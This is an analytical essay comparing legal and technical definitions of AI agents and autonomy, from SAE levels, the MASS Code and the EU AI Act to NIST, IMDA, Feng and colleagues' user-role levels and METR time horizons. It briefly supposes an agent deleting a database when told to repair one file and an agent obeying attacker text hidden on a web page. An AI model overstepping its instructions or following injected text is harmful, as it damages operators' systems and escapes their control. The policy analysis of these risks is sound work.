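NIST, NSA and CISA also define an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an operator tells an agent to repair one file and it deletes a database, an investigator can compare the deletion with the agent's instructions and limits, without working out how autonomous the agent was. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so an agent that obeys text an attacker hid on a web page generally hasn't caused a control incident.

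The vocabulary is still changing. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy and glossary of attacks on agentic systems, with comments due by December 18.

### The wording side by side

In March 2026, *Mind The Gap* found that the main treaties and legislation still had no generally used, binding definition of agentic AI. US federal law has defined an "electronic agent" since the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which prevents people from challenging a contract solely because such a program helped make it. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines an "AI agent", separately from its strict definition of autonomy.

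The table compares these with the Singapore and US guidance and with three other official descriptions that *Mind The Gap* examines.

| Text | Key wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act, 2000 | Acts "without review or action by an individual" at the time | An ordinary online checkout qualifies |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | An automated entity that senses, responds and acts "to achieve its goals" | A thermostat arguably qualifies |
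| New Zealand business guidance, 2025 | Works "by designing its workflow and using available tools" | A script with fixed steps does not qualify |
| New South Wales government guidance, 2025 | "Adapts continuously through learning" | An agent with a frozen model may not qualify |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, on "agentic AI" | An orchestrator that coordinates several agents | An agent working alone does not qualify |
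| IMDA, 2026 | Usually plans, decides and acts over multiple steps | Typical features, with no fixed boundary |
| NIST, January 2026 | A model with tools for "discretionary actions" | The request covers only agents that can change something outside themselves |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Acts autonomously "in service of a specified goal" | An agent that only reads also qualifies |

An ordinary LLM agent that works alone, uses tools and runs on a model that stays the same after release counts as an agent in New Zealand and the United States. It may not count as one in New South Wales, because it does not learn in the technical sense. *Mind The Gap* explains that what such guidance calls learning is usually stored text that the scaffold feeds back to an unchanged model. If using stored text counts as learning, the agent also qualifies in New South Wales.

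A legislature can also regulate agents without defining them. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies equally to chatbots and agents, so the parties don't have to argue about which one was involved.

### Five levels named after the user

SAE's levels of driving automation are the obvious model for ranking agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", so their levels, like SAE's, depend on how the system is designed.

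| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works but asks for the user's views, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off |
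| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment the same at every level to show that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that a very capable agent can still be at Level 2.

They also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has less autonomy and more agency. This is close to IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy.

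IMDA cites these levels but uses only four of them, leaving out the consultant. Its top level requires only that the agent need no approval, whereas at Level 5 the user also cannot change what the agent does, except with an emergency off-switch. A coding agent that runs unattended but accepts a new instruction halfway through would be at IMDA's top level but below Level 5.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent could therefore be at Level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, while another agent operates it and no person is involved. This definition makes sense for engineers who combine agents, but a legislature would have to write "human user" to rule out this case.

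Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as a way to check a developer's claims. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate, much as a major software update requires a new survey under the MASS Code.

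The proposed test of an agent's level is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it is at Level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a tester helps a little more in each round, and its level depends on how much help it needed to pass. A careless agent that never asks for anything and gets the work wrong would tend to receive a lower level than a competent one, although people may have more reason to worry about it. The result also depends on the tasks and the pass mark, so two certifiers could easily disagree.

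A regulator could more usefully check whether the agent can bypass the limits its developer claims. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA similarly advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions block them.

### Four dimensions and thirty products

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel prefer to rate agents on several scales at once. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they use four:

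- autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction
- efficacy, how far the agent can affect its environment
- goal complexity, how complicated a goal it can break down and pursue
- generality, the range of tasks and settings it can handle.

The result is a profile instead of a single level. A driverless taxi would score high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality, because it only drives. A chatbot without tools would score high on generality and low on efficacy. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around five dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, generality, learning and "temporal coherence", which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent.

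Profiles describe agents better than levels do, but a law must ultimately either apply to an agent or not. Setting a threshold on each of the four scales would give developers four results to dispute. A legislature would probably do better to choose the scale that matches its purpose. A rule against accidental damage could use efficacy, while generality is relevant to the EU AI Act's problem with agents that lack a particular purpose.

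The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, used public information and the five user roles to assign autonomy levels to 30 deployed agents. The 12 chat products were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, and the five browser agents were at Levels 4 to 5. The other 13 were business platforms, on which a customer builds an agent at Level 1 or 2 and may then run it at Levels 3 to 5.

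These ranges are wide, and for business platforms the customer largely determines the level. The developer of such a platform could not accurately declare one level for it, just as SCHUFA had difficulty knowing how lenders used its scores. According to the index, only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, so a regulator would have trouble checking a declared level from public documents.

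### One coding agent in three versions

Suppose a company has an agent that handles bug reports. It reads and edits code, runs tests, browses the web, and asks an engineer for approval before deploying a fix to the live website. In a second version, the company switches off this approval step. In a third, the agent runs unattended but can only read the code and show the engineer a diagnosis. The engineer can stop the second and third versions but cannot redirect them.

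| Scheme | Asks before going live | Goes live without asking | Only reads and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| IMDA | Large action-space, human approves | Large action-space, human observes | Small action-space, human observes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Less autonomy, more efficacy | More autonomy, more efficacy | More autonomy, less efficacy |
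| NIST, January | Within the request | Within the request | Probably outside it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October | SI agent | SI agent | SI agent |

The biggest disagreement is over the third version. Feng and colleagues' scale ranks it as high as the agent that can break the website, and above the one that asks first. They would answer that the missing tools affect its agency, which they treat separately from autonomy. This is true, but a statute that copied only the levels would impose its strictest duties on the least dangerous version, so the statute would also have to separate autonomy from agency.

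The NIST documents have the opposite weakness, because they group the first two versions together although one has a safeguard that the other lacks. IMDA's scheme and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's are the ones in the table that distinguish all three versions, but they require more than one judgment about each version.

All of these placements also depend on the engineer reading the fix before approving it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Level 4 users may rubber-stamp requests, and they point out that an agent carries a risk similar to that of a Level 5 agent if a simple approval is all that prevents it from causing harm.

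### Does a scale hide a difference in kind?

*Mind The Gap* objects to describing agents by level at all. A plain chatbot runs the model once and prints the text, whereas an agent's scaffold runs the model in a loop of tool calls and results. The paper treats this as a difference in architecture, and argues that placing both on a scale from more to less human involvement makes them look more alike than they are.

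*Mind The Gap* warns that a regulator who reserved "agentic" for Levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for Level 3 agents, which already use tools in a loop. The paper refers to a different scale from Feng and colleagues', but the same danger exists with theirs, because their Level 3 agents plan and work over long periods and may be able to delete files between consultations.

Defenders of levels can reasonably reply that a scale can have an entry condition. Feng and colleagues rank only agents, which they define as software systems containing AI models that take actions within an environment. A legislature could first ask whether a system uses tools in a loop, then rank those that do. The safe harbour comes from setting the legal threshold too high on the scale, which is a drafting mistake rather than a flaw in having levels.

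Defenders of level scales can also use their critics' own account of autonomy. *Mind The Gap* describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. But an agent makes many calls, and if a person confirms payments and deletions but not searches, the agent is autonomous in this sense only for the searches. Autonomy so described is a matter of degree, which is very close to what the levels rank.

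The loop is also an imprecise boundary. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. A chatbot that searches once and then replies has called a tool, but it is debatable whether it has entered a "continuous" loop. A rule based on the loop alone could cover most consumer chatbots, and it would treat an agent that asks permission before every tool call the same as one that never asks.

The criticism is strongest against laws that refer to autonomy without saying where it starts to matter, such as the EU AI Act, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy". It is weaker against IMDA's current framework, which deals directly with tools and permissions. *Mind The Gap* criticises only Singapore's 2020 framework, which sorted systems by whether a human was in the loop.

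### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) divide autonomy differently, into "goal autonomy" and "solution autonomy". Goal autonomy is the power to set the goal, which they think only the human user has. Solution autonomy is the power to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. The undersea arm of the 1970s had neither, because its operator wrote the goal and every step. An LLM agent has solution autonomy once it works out its own steps.

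This distinction explains why the official vocabularies seem to contradict each other. ISO/IEC 22989 requires something close to goal autonomy, while NIST and IMDA use "autonomous" to mean roughly that an agent chooses its own actions. An agent that is completely free to choose how to pursue a goal, but cannot choose the goal itself, is therefore automated under the ISO/IEC definition and autonomous under the others.

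Focusing on solution autonomy also makes legal sense, because when an agent causes damage, the user's goal is often harmless and the problem is how the agent pursued it. Reed and colleagues argue that solution autonomy makes an agent's actions hard to predict and weakens the usual assumption that whoever is responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. They would keep the organisation using the agent primarily responsible, but want regulators to take account of the developers and integrators who also shaped the risk.

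Solution autonomy distinguishes tools from agents well in the simplest cases. A script that sends a fixed message has none, and an agent that decides whether to search, ask or send has some. But a satnav also has some, because it chooses the route to a destination set by its driver, so the test needs another condition to exclude it. Reed and colleagues describe agentic AI as building on LLMs and acting directly through other systems. These conditions exclude an ordinary satnav, but the first names a specific technology, which may fall out of use while the law is still in force.

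The boundary between goal and means also depends on how the request is worded. If a manager tells a coding agent to "fix the login page", replacing the password system is a means, and perhaps an excessive one, but it is part of the goal if the manager asks for "a new password system that will fix the login page". A court would have to work out which choices the manager had left to the agent, and the typed request might be the only evidence.

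Agents that give work to other agents complicate this further. One agent might break a request into ten jobs and assign each to a separate agent, so each of the ten gets its goal from software. If a court looks at the whole arrangement, goal autonomy still belongs to the human, because the first agent only chose the means. If the ten agents come from different companies, though, each developer may be able to see only its own part, in which no human set the goal.

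## Four software systems under every definition: what the cases share and where they differ

The simplest way to compare the definitions is to apply them all to the same machines. Suppose an online shop runs four pieces of software:

- A backup script copies the shop's files to a second server every night, deletes copies more than 30 days old and emails an administrator if anything fails. A programmer wrote every step.
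- A chatbot uses an LLM to answer employees' questions in text. It has no tools, so it cannot search, send or change anything.
- A refund agent uses an LLM to read customers' complaints and can call four functions. It can look up an order, check whether a parcel has come back, pay a refund of up to 100 euros, or pass the case to an employee. The payment program rejects any larger sum, whatever the model requests.
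- A coding agent gets a task from a developer in the evening and works on it until morning. It has access to the web and to a command line, where it can run any program its account allows. Nobody watches it overnight.

The tests for cars, ships and weapons and the aviation levels do not legally apply to this software. Applying them by analogy means reading "driving" or "steering" as doing the job, and "target" as the file, order or record the system acts on. The other tests cover software, though some only define terms or give voluntary guidance.

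| Test | Backup script | Chatbot | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: SAE levels | Level 4 | Outside the scale | Level 4 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Cars: UK monitoring test | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Ships: MASS Code | Autonomous once tested | At most for analysis | Autonomous once tested | Probably not autonomous |
| Weapons: UN paragraph 25 | Covered when it deletes by age | Not covered | Covered | Usually covered |
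| ISO/IEC 22989 | Automated | At most automated | Automated | Automated, unless it can rewrite its own instructions |
| Aviation: EASA levels | Probably not AI | 1B | 3A | 3B |
| EU AI Act: AI system? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act: high-risk? | No | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Data protection: solely automated decision? | No | Only if staff follow it unread | Yes, though perhaps a minor one | Rarely |
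| Contracts: UNCITRAL Model Law | Not usually | No | Yes | If it buys something |
| NIST request, January 2026 | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| IMDA framework | Not an agent | Not an agent | Small action-space | Large action-space |

The script reaches Level 4 because it does the whole job and, if it fails, stops with the previous night's copy intact. The new edition of SAE International's standard, published in September 2026, describes Level 4 as automated driving with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk". It leaves out systems that only inform or warn the driver, so the chatbot is outside the scale.

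The refund agent seems closer to Level 4 than Level 3, even though it hands some cases to an employee. SAE International (2021) distinguishes a request to intervene from an ordinary alert. A Level 4 motorway feature may prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over when the motorway ends, but it stops safely if that person is asleep. Similarly, a refund of 150 euros waits in a queue until somebody reads it.

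The coding agent is also at Level 4 if it always restores the last working version before it stops. If it can stop halfway through changing a database and leave the rest to the developer, it is at Level 3, which treats the developer as on standby even when they are asleep at home.

The MASS Code gives the oddest result, because the coding agent has the most freedom of the four systems but would probably fail verification and not count as "autonomous". A tester can try the refund agent on lost parcels, duplicate orders and dishonest customers, but the conditions in which the coding agent will work are much harder to specify.

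Paragraph 25 covers the script because "copies more than 30 days old" describes a category, and the script has to find the copies that fit it. The paragraph would exclude the coding agent only if the developer named the exact files to change.

The chatbot is the only one of the four systems that cannot change anything. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it is the most likely of the four to be high-risk if its provider advertises it as suitable for any purpose and does not exclude uses such as recruitment.

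The refund agent decides alone whether to pay, but data protection law covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) cites EU guidance that defines a legal effect as any impact on a person's legal status or rights. A customer with a legal right to return a pair of shoes could argue that refusing even a 40-euro refund has a legal effect.

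The script acts without people but infers nothing, whereas the chatbot only infers answers. The refund agent and the coding agent both infer and act, so many of the tests treat them alike, even though the refund agent can lose the shop 100 euros at a time and the coding agent might delete the shop's website.

### Six variables

The definitions combine a small number of variables:

- absence of human intervention: whether a person approves, changes or stops an action while it is under way
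- duty to monitor: whether someone is supposed to be watching
- fallback: what happens, and who has to act, when the system fails
- stated conditions: whether someone has specified where and when the system is meant to work
- freedom over the goal or the means: how much the system chooses for itself
- design, capability or use: which facts an official looks at to establish the rest.

Nearly every definition includes the absence of human intervention, but this criterion does not separate the script, the refund agent and the coding agent, because all three act without approval. The definitions also differ on whose intervention matters. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that would be the customer, although only the shop's employees can stop a payment.

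If the shop hires a night engineer to watch the coding agent and stop it if necessary, the agent is no longer autonomous under the UK's monitoring test. But hiring the engineer doesn't change the agent's classification under the MASS Code or the US weapons directive as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

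Fallback is central to the rules for cars and ships but missing from the definitions of LLM agents. This is a serious omission, because an agent that stops halfway can do more damage than one that finishes. Under the IMO's MASS Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" when it is outside its operational envelope but has not reached a fallback state. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database leaves it in much the same state.

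Stated conditions matter most where an authority approves a product in advance, as with ships and aircraft. Unlike almost all the other definitions, the one in ISO/IEC 22989 depends on whether a system has freedom over its goal. The two agents differ from the script because they can choose the means.

Two otherwise identical tests can give different results depending on whether each is based on a system's design, capability or use, as happened with the email agent that asks before sending.

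### Disagreements that purpose explains, and some that it doesn't

Most of the disagreements in the table arise because the definitions serve different purposes. SAE's levels describe who does the driving, so it makes sense that a simple machine can reach Level 4. The AI Act is meant to cover software whose outputs nobody specified, so it makes sense that the script falls outside it. The MASS Code's label helps an owner get permission, which is a good reason to deny the label to anything untested. Paragraph 25 determines which weapons later paragraphs restrict, so its drafters had good reason to include untested weapons.

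Schuett argues similarly about the term "artificial intelligence", advising legislators to start from the risk they want to reduce instead of looking for one definition that suits every law. By the same reasoning, a single legal meaning of "autonomous" would be a mistake even if everyone agreed on it.

Other disagreements would remain even if all the instruments had the same purpose. ISO's robotics vocabulary and ISO/IEC 22989 are both meant to give engineers a common language, yet they classify the same robot vacuum cleaner differently. The ambiguity of "oversight" in ISO/IEC 22989 is a drafting problem.

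People also disagree about where a system ends. The refund agent has a spending limit only if the payment program counts as part of the system. The same dispute has reached weapons policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A definition that covered only the drone or missile would leave out software elsewhere that had chosen the target.

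Some disagreements reflect conflicting interests, as when China proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that would exclude any weapon with an off switch. Others come from confusion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix up semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, even though the US directive defines the first two separately.

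### Autonomy as a relation

The Defense Science Board, the US military advisory board that rejected autonomy levels, had a more basic objection to most definitions. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argues for treating autonomy as something that helps people and machines accomplish a mission together, rather than as an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle. People and machines divide the work differently across functions and phases of a mission, so a vehicle can be at several levels at once.

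The board proposed that designers consider three things instead of levels: whom each function serves, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and what a design gives up. For example, a plan optimised for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes autonomy as an idealised account of how a machine, its work and its situation interact. A household thermostat seems autonomous because its task is so narrow, but it would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

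Autonomy can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to cope alone, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA engineers gave the early Mars rovers less freedom than the rovers' abilities might have justified, because a failure would have been expensive. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle.

The backup script shows why this is useful. It runs with almost no outside control, but it works properly without help only while nothing unusual happens. If criminals encrypt the shop's files, the same script copies the useless versions every night and, after 30 days, deletes the last good ones.

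The argument is persuasive as a description. It has less authority than it would if the two publications were independent, because Bradshaw and colleagues wrote partly in response to the board's report and quote it at length. The board had also been asked to find ways for the armed forces to use more autonomy, and it worried that definitions were feeding fears of uncontrolled machines. Its reassurance that humans supervise every system to some degree is too loose for a court, because it would cover the coding agent, whose supervisor is asleep.

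### Certifying a relation before sale

One objection to treating autonomy as a relation between a system and its deployment is that an authority cannot certify that relation before sale, because the deployment does not exist yet. A customer may run the coding agent on a copy of their code in a sealed environment or let it work on their live website. If the agent's autonomy depends on that choice, the developer cannot know at release how the law will classify it.

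This objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer can declare a task and a setting and have an authority assess the system for both. Bradshaw and colleagues' description allows this, since it includes anticipated interactions as well as observed ones. Crane manufacturers similarly publish load charts, even though the safe load depends on the ground and the angle of the arm. SAE International calls the combination of a level and an operational design domain a "usage specification". The certificate for an autonomous ship is likewise based on a record of who performs and supervises each function.

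Customers also change the setting in which a system is used, which is a harder problem. The Defense Science Board found that American forces often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, and used many of them in ways the developers had not anticipated. Arming the Predator drone was one example. A certificate that covered only unarmed surveillance would have been little help in assessing the armed version.

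Autonomous systems are also difficult to test. Military testers traditionally repeat a planned scenario and compare the system's response with a specification. An autonomous system may reach its goal in a way nobody planned, so the board wanted testers to predict its decisions and state how uncertain their predictions were. Test ranges were poorly equipped for this and often aborted a test when a vehicle left its scripted path. In many cases the vehicle was damaged or destroyed. The autonomous technology already in the field had bypassed formal testing because it was urgently needed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

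The relational view is therefore compatible with certification, but it limits what a certificate can cover. The refund agent's 100-euro limit holds for every customer whose payment program enforces it, so an authority can certify the agent and the payment program together. Whether employees read the cases the agent passes on depends on the shop, so a law can ensure that they do only by placing a duty on the shop. So much depends on the coding agent's setting that a buyer would learn very little from a certificate for the agent alone.

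### Five requirements for a workable criterion

Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US legal principles and good legislative practice. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each element should correspond to something observable or documented, so that courts can apply it without deep technical expertise.

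The seven cases suggest a slightly different list, because they also show how companies and governments get around definitions. A developer should be able to classify a system before release, and an outsider should be able to check the classification. The criterion should be hard to evade, correspond to the risk and stay valid as systems change.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the credit agency's duties depended on how lenders used its scores, so a developer in its place could not settle its legal position before release. A rule that depends on later use can work for compensating people afterwards, but not for deciding who must test a product beforehand. Britain's authorisation scheme for self-driving cars avoids this problem because the manufacturer learns its legal position before the feature drives anyone.

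Britain's 2011 test was whether an aircraft understood its orders, which an outsider could not check. Compliance with the MASS Code is much easier to check because the code requires test reports and a survey.

Schuett considers capabilities easy to define precisely, because a system can either physically manipulate its environment or not. That is true of capabilities an inspector can check by looking at a machine's parts or an account's permissions, such as whether the refund agent can pay money. It is much less true of skills. For example, METR's measurements of what a model can do depend partly on which scaffold METR chooses.

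Schuett's list doesn't include evasion, but the cases give good reason to add it. A carmaker can avoid California's permits by declaring its system Level 2. The EU AI Act is harder to evade because a company that claims a narrow purpose for its product must also advertise it for that narrow purpose, and so give up sales.

Definitions of autonomy are worst at tracking risk. Feng and colleagues' scale rates the read-only coding agent as more autonomous than the one that asks before changing a live website, even though the second could do more damage. Dayos tracked risk better by sorting its IT agent's requests partly by how much damage a mistake would do.

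No single feature is likely to be a reliable measure of a system's risk. Schuett points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to injure anyone. Schuett therefore recommends combining features. In one example, a law covers facial recognition only when police or similar bodies use it and it relies on a particular kind of machine learning.

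A criterion can stop being valid because the product changes or because the technology does. The MASS Code requires new surveys when the product changes. Changes in technology are harder to plan for, and the New South Wales guidance may already leave out agents with frozen models.

The September 2026 edition of SAE International's standard rewords the short descriptions but keeps the six levels and still assigns roles according to the system's design.

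The United States has chosen a faster review schedule for weapons. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. Frequent review keeps a definition current but makes it harder to settle a classification in advance. The directive applies from design and development through use in the field, so a manufacturer could start a weapon under one definition and deliver it under another. A transitional rule for projects already under way would reduce the problem.

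The MASS Code probably comes closest to meeting all five requirements, but its surveys and sea trials are expensive. An owner can afford them for a ship that will work for decades. The shop's refund agent might get a new model every few months, and a full survey each time could cost more than the refunds.

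## Open-endedness as a legal criterion

People who want to use open-endedness as the line between tools and agents usually have a simple contrast in mind: a script does one job and stops, while an agent can keep finding things to do. But the word has at least four senses, and a system can be open-ended in one of them and not in the others:

- Its goal is vague, as when a developer tells a coding agent to "improve the website".
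- Its run has no set end, so it continues until somebody stops it.
- Its range of tasks has no set limit, so users may ask it for anything.
- Its output stays new, however much of it people have already seen.

The online shop's backup script has a precise goal and a single task but no end date. The chatbot takes any question but stops after each answer. The coding agent takes any job a developer can describe, but its run ends in the morning. A statute that used "open-ended" without defining it could therefore cover the script and exempt the coding agent, or do the reverse, depending on which sense a judge chose.

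### A vague goal

Whether a goal is vague depends on the person who types it. A developer can give the same coding agent a vague goal, such as a better checkout page, or a precise one, such as a green button. The company that makes the agent cannot know before release what customers will type, so it cannot classify its product on this basis. Vague instructions created a similar problem for the ISO/IEC test of whether a system can modify its goal.

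An outsider can read the customer's request in the logs afterwards, but the customer can make almost any goal look precise by adding a number. "Raise sales by 5%" is a clear target, yet it leaves the agent free to advertise fake discounts. Precision is also a poor guide to danger, since "delete the customer database" is a precise instruction.

Vagueness still matters, because mistakes are harder to notice when nobody has defined success. The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

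A developer can reduce the problem of vague instructions by having the agent ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own, it did so about 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. After an accident, a court could reasonably consider whether the instructions were careless and whether the agent should have asked about them. But vagueness is much less useful for deciding in advance which products need testing.

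### A run with no set end

Taken literally, this sense gives bad results. The script, the chatbot and the refund agent all stay in service indefinitely, while the coding agent, which could do the most damage, stops every morning. If each job counts as a separate run, none of the four systems is open-ended. A legislature would more likely set a time threshold and regulate any agent that works for longer than, say, 30 minutes without a person involved.

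Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works on a request before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A 30-minute threshold would have covered fewer than one run in a thousand in October and more than one in a thousand in January.

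The figure did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks part of the increase came from users trusting the agent more and giving it harder work. Newer users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5%, which suggests that many of them were watching the agent.

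Run length therefore depends on customers' habits, which a developer cannot know before release. It also depends on speed. Anthropic sells a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which could bring an agent below the threshold without changing what it does. A developer could also evade the rule by making the agent pause every 29 minutes to ask an unnecessary question.

A system can also be highly autonomous without being dangerous. Anthropic had its model rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' software for autonomy and risk, on scales from 1 to 10. Automated checks that a system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are rough, because a model assigned them and some of the calls were probably simulations, but the higher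 risk rating for moving chemicals is plausible.

### Eight hours in 2025 and 2026

A legislature could instead set a threshold for task difficulty, using METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR now runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need rises. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

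GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a legislature had decided in August 2025 to regulate any agent with a horizon above eight hours, a full working day. The table shows what would have happened as METR published its measurements.

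| Date | Measurement | Above eight hours? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5: about 2 hours 17 minutes | No |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: about 5 hours | Probably not |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 | Probably |
| May 2026 | METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours | Yes, for any model in that range, but nobody can tell by how much |

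The threshold would have gone from far out of reach to probably passed in about six months, and forecasting would not have helped much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought forecasts like this one were much too conservative.

A company near the line would also have ample grounds to dispute the measurement. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

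*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is much more certain and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A legislature could therefore let the threshold rise with the trend, but an agent regulated this year would then be exempt next year, although it could still do the same damage.

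The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

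Even an exact horizon would not show whether an agent works alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's system can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

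### Output that stays new

The idea of output that stays new comes from research on artificial life and evolution. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define it formally and argue that an AI able to outperform people across a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended in this sense. They were writing for researchers, but a law that used the idea would need a definition this exact.

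In this definition, a system produces a series of outputs and an observer tries to predict them. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended to that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: wherever the observer stops learning, every future output has a later one that is harder to predict.

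Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: the more outputs the observer has seen, the easier it is to predict any given future one.

These conditions exclude both a television that shows random static and one that keeps switching between unrelated channels. The static fails the novelty condition because, once the viewer has learned the odds of each dot being light or dark, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. The switching channels keep surprising the viewer, but they fail the learnability condition because the earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one.

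In the case of the backup script, suppose the shop's staff add either two files or none each day, with equal probability, and never delete any. The administrator's best prediction of how many files a future night's copy will contain is the current number plus one for each night until then. Each day the staff add one more or one fewer file than predicted, so the expected squared error (the average of the error multiplied by itself) grows by one for each night ahead and equals T − t.

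| Copies seen so far | Error for night 12 | Error for night 15 | Error for night 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 14 | Already seen | 1 | 6 |

The error grows along each row, so the copies are novel, and it shrinks down each column, so they are learnable. The script is therefore open-ended to this administrator, even though it contains no AI. The definition excludes pure noise but doesn't exclude randomness that accumulates.

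An auditor looking at the same copies could instead conclude that the script is not open-ended. Suppose the auditor wants to predict only how many files the staff added on a given day. The best guess is always one and the expected squared error is always 1, so no day is harder to predict than another and more history does not help.

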